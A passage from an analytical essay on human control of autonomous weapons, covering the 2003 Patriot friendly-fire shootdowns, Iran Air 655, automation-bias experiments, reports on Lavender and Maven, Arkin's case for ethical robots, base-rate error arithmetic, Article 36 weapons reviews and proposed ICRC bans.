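The number of machines per person matters in the same way. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone proposes a target every ten minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking then takes all of the operator's time. With 200 drones, the number Chinese state television showed under one soldier, the average check could last only three seconds. Real targets also tend to appear in bursts, so the queue is longest when mistakes are most likely.

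### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. The other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

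The first was a British Tornado. It was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the board of inquiry had found no single cause. One contributing factor was that the aircraft's identification equipment, which answers radio challenges to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The British report also listed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training as factors.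 According to Hawley, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look, but they left it in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it. Hawley thinks that the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The new procedure had increased human control on paper, since no launcher could fire without a person's order, but the officer who gave the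 order did not understand what it would do.

The causes of both accidents went back years. Hawley found that tests before the war had shown Patriot confusing one kind of target with another, but that operators' training had not included this information. The organisation's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". Officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

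The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, almost a third of all alarms would be false, and crews who had learned to trust every alarm were badly prepared for that.

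Supporters of strict human control see Patriot as evidence that a crew can be nominally in charge without having real control. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight of the system's major actions. Defenders of automation can reply that Patriot stopped the missiles, that the friend-or-foe equipment performed "very poorly", and that people misidentify targets too. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The defenders' reply holds for missile defence in general, but it does not justify using the automatic mode in a crowded sky.

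### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and controls weapons. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and reported an F-14 fighter. Others in the control room later called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer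 radio warnings, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that it might be a threat. According to the inquiry, stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part.

Aegis held the airliner's correct altitude and code, but the crew had to put these together, and the large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty's inquiry recommended that the Navy look at changing the display. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. This slightly oversimplifies the case, because much of the correct information seems to have been lost on its way to the captain, rather than seen and disbelieved.

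People who favour more automation conclude that the passengers would have lived if the crew had relied on the machine's data. The records support this on altitude and the code, but they do not show that an automatic system would have held its fire. That would have depended on the rules its crew had set for an aircraft approaching a ship in battle and ignoring warnings. People who favour human control conclude instead that the captain needed better displays, more time and colleagues who would question the first report.

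The two cases also show that supervisors cannot simply be told to trust the machine more or less, since more trust might have saved the Airbus and less might have saved the Tornado. Supervisors have to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and the Patriot crews had received no training in that. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the documents on human performance in the Patriot programme, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

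### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Accidents show that misplaced trust can kill, but not how common such trust is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024) tested this on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.

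In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation. They were told it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the source's testing and training were either extensive or unfinished. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then change their first answer, and they did so in 23% of these rounds. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge producing too much confidence.

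The experiment measures reliance on advice, which is not always bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

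| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most informative because it covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. On this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was unfinished, while this difference had little effect on the public.

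The last row probably overstates aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are about what they would have got by counting every easy round with AI advice. Many people in that row may already have been right and had no reason to change their answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

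Neither study resembles combat closely. Nobody's life was at stake, cadets are not experienced officers, and the design could not capture errors of omission. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas operators of real targeting software usually see the machine's proposal first. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly such proposals influence operators.

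### Lavender and the war against Iran

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to these accounts, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly whether the target was a man.

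The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewing a target took only seconds is probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

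These accounts still conflict. An army can require independent examination while its officers rush it, and one officer may have spent 20 seconds per name at one stage of the war without that being typical. Records of how long approvals took would largely settle the matter, but the army has not published any. The pressure to rush comes from the number of names. Checking the reported 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take one person about 200 hours, and half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. If Kahn and colleagues are right, though, automation bias was not the main problem, because commanders had knowingly accepted a certain rate of error, and a more attentive officer at the last step would have been following the same policy.

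The evidence from the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran is thinner. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets using image recognition and other software. With it, commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. They also report that twenty people in an Army corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output was comparable, each person handled about a hundred times as much work.

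Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that the military also used tools from the AI company Anthropic in its Iran operations. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement covers who has authority, but not how long people reviewed the AI's output or how often they rejected it. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

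*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that reports of civilian casualties in Iran added to concern about algorithms in targeting. In the gravest case, a strike on a primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon has announced an investigation. Bloomberg's report does not say that software proposed the school as a target, and outdated maps or a human analyst's mistake could have led to the same strike.

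### Remedies

Better displays are the cheapest remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could, for example, hide the software's label until the officer has entered a judgement, or show the evidence against a target as prominently as the evidence for it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software could check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, which might help when a school stands beside a naval base.

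The evidence on training is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, although Kahn and colleagues cannot show that training caused the difference. The Army changed Patriot training after 2003, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that when the Army tested revised software and a new command post in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, partly because the unit had not been properly trained for the test. Ten years later he wrote that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Simulators help less than one might expect because the extreme situations in which a person must intervene are the hardest to reproduce. Crews also tend to change jobs before they become truly proficient.

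The arithmetic above implies limits on workload, which an army can meet by either adding supervisors or slowing the machines down. The 2006 command post was a step toward adding supervisors, since the Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The post's disappointing test suggests that more staff cannot make up for poor training.

Forced delays have a clearer record, and a clear drawback. The standby rule failed because an officer misunderstood it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a stricter rule, forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war, so they shot down no more allied aircraft. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and calls it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. An hour's delay may do little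 harm to a planned strike on a building, however.

An army could audit whether this supervision works by logging how long each approval takes and how often officers reject a proposal, then comparing approvals with what investigators later find at the site. It could also plant known false targets in the queue and count how many the officers catch, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published such figures for the systems described here, so outsiders have to judge their supervision from leaks and official assurances.

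### What a person's approval is worth

Some people conclude from this evidence that nominal human control calls for stricter rules, while others conclude that a person's approval adds little and armies would do better to perfect the machine.

How much control a human approver has depends largely on how many of the machine's mistakes they catch. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An approver who catches 80 of the mistakes leaves 20 wrongful strikes, while one who catches ten leaves 90, though both are "in the loop". An approver who also rejects hundreds of correct proposals makes the weapon less useful, and in missile defence, wrongly rejecting a target may let through a missile that kills the people below.

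US experience with automated air defences supports the case for stricter rules. For roughly 20 years, US policy required "positive human control" over these systems without clearly defining it. Hawley found that the policy had little effect, because developers and users thought that little more than "a warm body" at the control station met the requirement. A treaty that merely required a human to approve each attack could have just as little effect. To change anything, it would have to specify how much time, information and training the approver needs, and how an army should show that approvers catch errors.

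The sceptics are right when the approver has only the machine's data. Approval from another person looking at the same false radar track would probably not have saved the F/A-18. A pilot watching live video, or a controller who knows which friendly aircraft are due to return, has information that the software lacks and can correct its mistakes. Hawley himself wants highly automated defence against large missile salvos, where people cannot keep up. But most bombing of fixed targets allows time for a real check, and abolishing approval there because officers have rushed it would leave nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

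## Whether developers can build weapons that obey the law of war

If human approval catches few mistakes, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes might protect civilians better than a more attentive supervisor would. The legal case for human control rests partly on the claim that developers cannot build such a weapon.

### The argument from the law of war

The argument is that attacks must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, that this takes judgement about situations that keep changing, and that machines cannot make such judgements reliably, so people must make them.

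Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019 that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as the ICRC notes in its position paper. The second also has wide support, because the legal definitions refer to circumstances. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge that an enemy column is about to cross may meet both conditions today and neither next week. Judging proportionality requires even more context. Destroying a tank that blocks the only road out of a besieged town brings the attacker a greater advantage than destroying the same tank in a repair yard, so the law would permit more civilian harm. Software might estimate how many people are standing near the tank, but that harm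 must also be weighed against the military advantage of destroying it.

The third premise is about technology, so it could be true of today's weapons and false of later ones. The conclusion also assumes that people make these judgements better than machines do. People can fail at them too, as when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having legal rules, training and correct radar data.

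The ICRC also argues that the law places its duties on human beings, who cannot hand them over to software, however good it is. The rule on precautions, for example, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But this argument does not require anyone to check the targets after a weapon is activated. A commander who activates it with good grounds for expecting every strike to be lawful has made a human judgement.

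Lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack and when it begins, and the answers determine how strong a commander's grounds must be for expecting the weapon's strikes to be lawful. The ICRC considers each selection and engagement of a target a separate attack, and holds that all of them begin when the weapon is activated. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make in the whole area and period would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC points to the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

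The duty to take precautions also affects the choice of weapon. According to the ICRC, commanders cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If a remotely piloted drone could do the job and allow a last look at the target, they may have to use it. However, the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty therefore restricts armies much less where jamming has made piloted drones useless, which is also where they have the strongest reason to want autonomy.

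### A surrendering soldier, a farmer with a rifle and an empty bus

Soldiers surrender in many ways, and the law does not prescribe a single sign. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate, according to research that the ICRC cites. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier bringing a rifle to his shoulder. Software trained on thousands of filmed surrenders would probably learn the standard gesture, but it would have more trouble with a wounded man who crawls towards the enemy line for help, because his movement looks like an advance. This problem is the strongest argument for the third premise, and careful planning cannot solve it, since the man was a lawful target when the commander launched the weapon. He dies unless the weapon or someone watching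 recognises that he no longer is one.

A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep or walking to an ambush. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in cases of doubt attackers must presume that a person is a civilian. Whether someone is taking a direct part can depend on motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. No sensor measures motive, and a soldier 300 metres away cannot see it, but soldiers can watch the man for an hour, ask his neighbours, or know that farmers in the district carry rifles. A machine could follow the presumption literally and fire only at people who are already shooting. That would protect most farmers, but the weapon would be of little use to an army against an ambush.

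The weapon may correctly identify the bus that carried troops an hour ago by its white colour and length, but the soldiers have since got off. A pilot who attacked on the same hour-old report without looking inside would make the same mistake. This example therefore supports a rule about fresh information more directly than a rule about who decides. In practice the two are linked, because a person with a radio may hear that the soldiers have left, which a generalised target profile does not include.

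### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues against the demand for human control by comparing machines with soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, he accepts that no machine will obey the law perfectly. He asks only that machines obey it better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, which he considers a low standard.

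Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent of each group agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically, and those who had lost a team member reported more violations. Most of these troops had received ethics training, so Arkin doubts that more training would solve the problem.

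Arkin argues that machines feel no anger or desire for revenge and don't need to protect themselves. The last point is probably his best argument. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night and ignores every signal to stop, the driver may be a suicide bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital. Soldiers who wait to find out may die, so they shoot. A robot can wait until the car reaches it, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. A shorter version of Arkin's case in IEEE Spectrum describes this as assuming risk on behalf of the noncombatant, which soldiers learn to do but some find difficult in practice.

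Arkin adds that machines can combine more information, from better sensors, than a person can in the time available. They also need not distort data under stress, which he thinks the crew of the Vincennes did. Robots that work alongside soldiers could record violations, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer of them.

If he is right, a strict rule of human control would lead to more deaths. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill a hundred civilians in a campaign and machines would kill fifty. A government that insisted on using soldiers would have to explain why having a person make the decision mattered more than preventing fifty deaths.

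### Replies, and the missing comparison

Arkin's argument about self-preservation supports unmanned weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. A remote pilot is also in no danger from the car at the checkpoint and can wait just as long. Arkin does note abuses with piloted drones and worries that distance numbs the people who kill. That is a separate argument against remote pilots, and a weaker one, because numbness does not force anyone to shoot early.

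A weapon can serve a motive for killing civilians without sharing it. Arkin lists several such motives, including ethnic cleansing, punishment and strategic usefulness, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But if Ukrainian officials are right about the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, people had trained its software to attack propane tanks, and it did so without malice. A soldier can refuse an order to carry out such an attack. Developers could try to build robots that can refuse too, but *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, which also sees promise in such robots, lists the military's possible reluctance to give them this right among the counterarguments.

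Errors also spread differently among autonomous weapons than among soldiers. An angry soldier endangers the people within range of his rifle, but the next soldier may be calm. If a software fault makes one drone mistake a certain tractor for a rocket launcher, every drone with that software will make the same mistake until someone finds the fault. One correction can then repair all of them.

Little evidence compares machines with soldiers, though that comparison would decide the matter. Arkin's figures cover only humans, and he reports no test of machines against soldiers. The Iraq survey is also an imperfect baseline because it mostly measured attitudes, blows and damage to property, whereas the question about autonomous weapons is how often they would kill the wrong people. Arkin said it was too early to say whether his project would succeed. The "daunting problems" he listed included turning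 the law into rules that a machine can apply in real time and building software that can tell combatants from noncombatants.

Later evidence does not fill the gap. In Ukraine's 2026 trial of guided drones, manufacturers passed by hitting a moving armoured vehicle, which gives little indication of how often the software would lock onto a civilian one. The experiments on aircraft identification measured people's trust in a machine's advice, not the machine's accuracy. The ICRC says that new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians, but it is judging military AI in general, including software that only advises people. Varella's account of the Geneva talks for a disarmament campaign (2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in early 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power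 fully autonomous weapons". His statement went against the wishes of a paying customer, the Pentagon, which was pressing his company to loosen its terms of use. But he was speaking about large general-purpose models, and a weapon that recognises the radar signal of an air-defence battery does not need one.

A fair test would show soldiers, machines, and soldiers with machine advice the same scenes, including people surrendering, civilian traffic and decoys. It would count both wrongful attacks and missed targets. A machine could meet Arkin's standard for one kind of target but not another. For example, it might recognise tanks better than a tired gunner does but be worse at recognising a person who is surrendering.

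### How a 2% error rate becomes 45%

Even if a weapon scored well in such a test, a commander could not predict from the score alone how many of its attacks would be wrong, because that also depends on what is in the area. In an example with invented figures, an area contains 10 tanks and 390 civilian vehicles. The weapon recognises 95% of the tanks, mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it identifies as a tank.

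An autonomous weapon might attack 95% of the tanks it encounters and 2% of the civilian vehicles. If it encounters 10 tanks and 390 civilian vehicles, it will attack an average of 9.5 tanks and 7.8 civilian vehicles, so about 45% of its attacks will be on civilian vehicles. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the weapon classifies 98% of civilian vehicles correctly, but civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 39 to one, so even 2% of them is close to the number of tanks.

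| Invented case | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 civilian vehicles in the area | 9.5 | 7.8 | 45% |
| 20 civilian vehicles in the area | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 390 civilian vehicles, false matches cut to 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 390 civilian vehicles, enemy disguises half of the tanks | about 5 | 7.8 | about 61% |

With only 20 civilian vehicles in the area, the same weapon attacks 0.4 of them on average, and the share of wrong attacks falls to about 4%. To reach that rate in the busier area, developers would have to make false matches 20 times rarer. A commander can get the same improvement by drawing a smaller box on the map, if the box still contains the tanks.

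A longer search has the same effect as a larger area. If the tanks are parked, the weapon encounters more passing civilian vehicles but no more tanks. Limits on area and duration therefore provide much of the protection for civilians that people might expect from better software, and a commander can check them with a map and a clock.

Whether the 4% case is lawful is less clear. The weapon still has about a one-in-three chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and it wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. A more permissive lawyer would reply that soldiers and pilots also make mistakes and that the law requires feasible precautions, not certainty. On either reading, a commander who knew the figures would find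 the 45% case very hard to justify.

### Why developers cannot be sure of their own weapons

The example assumes that the commander knows the error rates. Developers measure them on test data, and a weapon may behave differently on anything outside that data. The software that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves had an excellent record until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Testers have to think of such cases before they can test for them, and a war produces objects that nobody photographed in peacetime, such as burnt-out cars, makeshift armour and tractors towing artillery.

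The number of tests needed is also a problem. By a standard statistical rule, if a weapon passes 3,000 independent trials without a false match, its makers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of false matches is below one in a thousand, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Ten landscapes, five kinds of weather, and day and night make 100 combinations, and testing each one to that standard would take 300,000 trials. Simulations can run that many trials cheaply, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts synthetic data among the reasons why software may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers who release a weapon anyway are deciding how much untested risk is acceptable, and civilians will bear most of that risk, in a country that may not even be a party to the war.

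Enemies will also try to create the conditions in which the software fails. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a symposium in May 2025 where lawyers and engineers discussed a case in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognise them. This trick mainly protects the tanks. Civilians would be in more danger if someone altered the appearance of a school bus so that software identified it as a military transport, which Buchan describes as a possibility. Attackers might also break into the system during development or use and change what it attacks. A human pilot can be fooled too, but would probably find tyres on a tank odd and look again.

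Bias in the data is harder to notice because the weapon may work just as it did in testing. If most of the fighters in the training images are young men in loose clothing, the software may learn to classify such men as fighters wherever it detects them. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce this bias but never eliminate it, and that it would harm groups that already suffer discrimination. Arkin could answer that the soldiers who regarded every Iraqi noncombatant as an insurgent were biased too. This answer has some force, but an investigator can ask a soldier why he fired, while a developer may be unable to say which features of an image led the software to a match. Bias matters less when the targets are warships or radars rather than people, since few civilians own anything that looks like a warship.

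Some systems keep learning after activation, so the weapon in the field is no longer the one that engineers tested. Developers can avoid this by freezing the software before launch. Freezing does not make swarms predictable, because the drones react to one another and may behave in ways that nobody programmed. The ICRC notes that developers can describe such behaviour only in probabilities, and doubts that a commander could then anticipate a swarm's effects well enough to limit them. Gunners also work with probabilities, but their shells scatter around a point they chose, in a pattern that armies have measured for over a century.

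### Legal reviews and weapons that change

States must already check new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject the weapon or attach conditions, such as using it only in stable surroundings or under direct human control throughout.

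More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. The United States and Israel have not joined but still review their weapons, which the United States does as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute article, US lawyers mainly ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category.

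Legal review suits a weapon that stays the same, such as a shell that still behaves as it did when lawyers approved it ten years ago. The ICRC (2019) observed on its law and policy blog that if a system changes its own functioning after activation, its review would in effect become invalid as soon as the army deployed it. Even if the software is frozen, reviewers depend on test results that they may not be able to interpret. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes well between civilians and combatants, its good record may be due more to luck than to judgement.

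Updates are the more common difficulty. If an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, an army may want retrained software within hours. When soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, US Army rules invalidate its legal approval and require a central legal office to review it again. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep pace with a war like the one in Ukraine. They suggest that lawyers in the field carry out the first review, that commands closer to the fighting approve some modifications, and that the Army define more strictly which changes require a new review.

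Buchan's analysis suggests a weakness in this plan. Lawyers and commanders near the front may lack the technical knowledge to judge AI, and may have no access to engineers who have it. They may not realise, for example, that software retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres may also mistake lorries carrying tyres for tanks. If the update restores recognition to 95% but raises false matches from 2% to 4%, the weapon in the invented example attacks nearly 16 civilian vehicles along with the 9.5 tanks. The update would look like a success to the unit that asked for it, because the weapon is hitting tanks again. A partial remedy would be to require every update to pass a fixed test that includes plenty of civilian vehicles, which a computer could run in minutes.

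Lawyers disagree about how often to review weapons. Australia plans to extend reviews over an autonomous weapon's whole life, while Buchan thinks a new review is needed only after a material change, such as when software for defending a network becomes able to attack the enemy's. He also thinks programs like Lavender need review as "means" of warfare because they help select targets, even though people make the final decision. The US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so it may not cover such programs.

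Outsiders can seldom tell how strict a review was, since states usually keep the results secret for security reasons. Reviewers also apply the law as their own government understands it. A government that thinks a commander may accept the 4% risk will approve a weapon that another government would reject, and both will have complied with Article 36. The ICRC therefore regards reviews as essential but not as a substitute for common limits.

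### Banning weapons that target people

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the Geneva expert group for two limits on autonomous weapons. It wanted a ban on those that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and it wanted all others restricted to targeting objects that are military by nature. The group's draft at the time contained neither limit, though earlier drafts had included the second.

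The case for the ban starts with the surrendering soldier and the farmer, whose legal status depends on gestures, intentions and wounds that a general profile cannot capture. Using many such weapons at once makes this problem worse. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a large swarm unable to recognise surrender might have that result even if nobody ordered it. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces.

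The ICRC also relies on precedent to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States adopted rules in 1980, and tightened them in 1996, to make landmines safer through measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. In 1997 most states decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s before armies had used them on the battlefield, and the ICRC counts these bans among the most successful. It says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects, so they would give up little by agreeing to a ban now. The reports from Ukraine, if accurate, suggest that armies are starting to use them against people too. Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can find infantry on their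 own, whereas they had no pressing need for blinding lasers.

The second limit is to target only objects that are military by nature. Other objects can count as military because of their location, purpose or use, but they can lose that status before a weapon arrives. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. According to the ICRC, a weapon is unlikely to confuse a submarine with a merchant ship, but a utility truck full of soldiers looks like the trucks in which civilians flee.

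This limit reduces the danger without removing it. A weapon homing in on a tank could still kill a crew climbing out with their hands up. Some armies use the same armoured hull for troop carriers and ambulances, and the law protects the ambulances. The limit would also affect opponents unequally. An army could hardly use autonomous weapons against an armed group that moves in pickup trucks, while the group could use them against the army's tanks.

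Russia, the United States and some other states oppose any new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough (Reuters, 2026). That position rules out both limits. In March 2026 the United States also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella. Some delegations object that the existing law of war does not contain concepts such as human control. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its words are already in the law. Several military powers also claim that they need autonomous weapons for their security and that regulating these weapons could endanger their populations, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. She campaigns against these governments' position, so she may not present it as persuasively as they would.

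The claim that existing law suffices would be more convincing if governments agreed on what it requires. If it already forbids nearly every autonomous attack on people, as the ICRC's analysis implies, states that obey it would lose little by accepting a ban. If it allows some of these attacks, a ban would forbid lawful ones, and governments can fairly ask what they would get in return. For example, an army might guard a remote ammunition depot at night with a gun that stands inside two fences and behind warning signs, and fires at anyone who crosses the inner fence. Most of the people it shot would be attackers, but it would also fire at wounded people trying to surrender, or at children who had found a hole in the fence. A ban would deny the army this gun so that nobody has to rely on every other army to keep equally strict fences, signs and hours.

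## Whether anyone can be held responsible for what the weapon does

If the gun guarding the depot shot a child who had crawled through the fence, the soldiers who switched it on would never have seen her, and its engineers might have warned the army that it could not recognise children. Some philosophers think such cases can create a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. If autonomous weapons create such gaps, armies have a reason to keep people in control even of a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

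### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote mainly about lifts, diagnostic software and robot pets, but his argument is general:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator or the manufacturer has this control. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it answers for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
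3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither therefore has enough control, and it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

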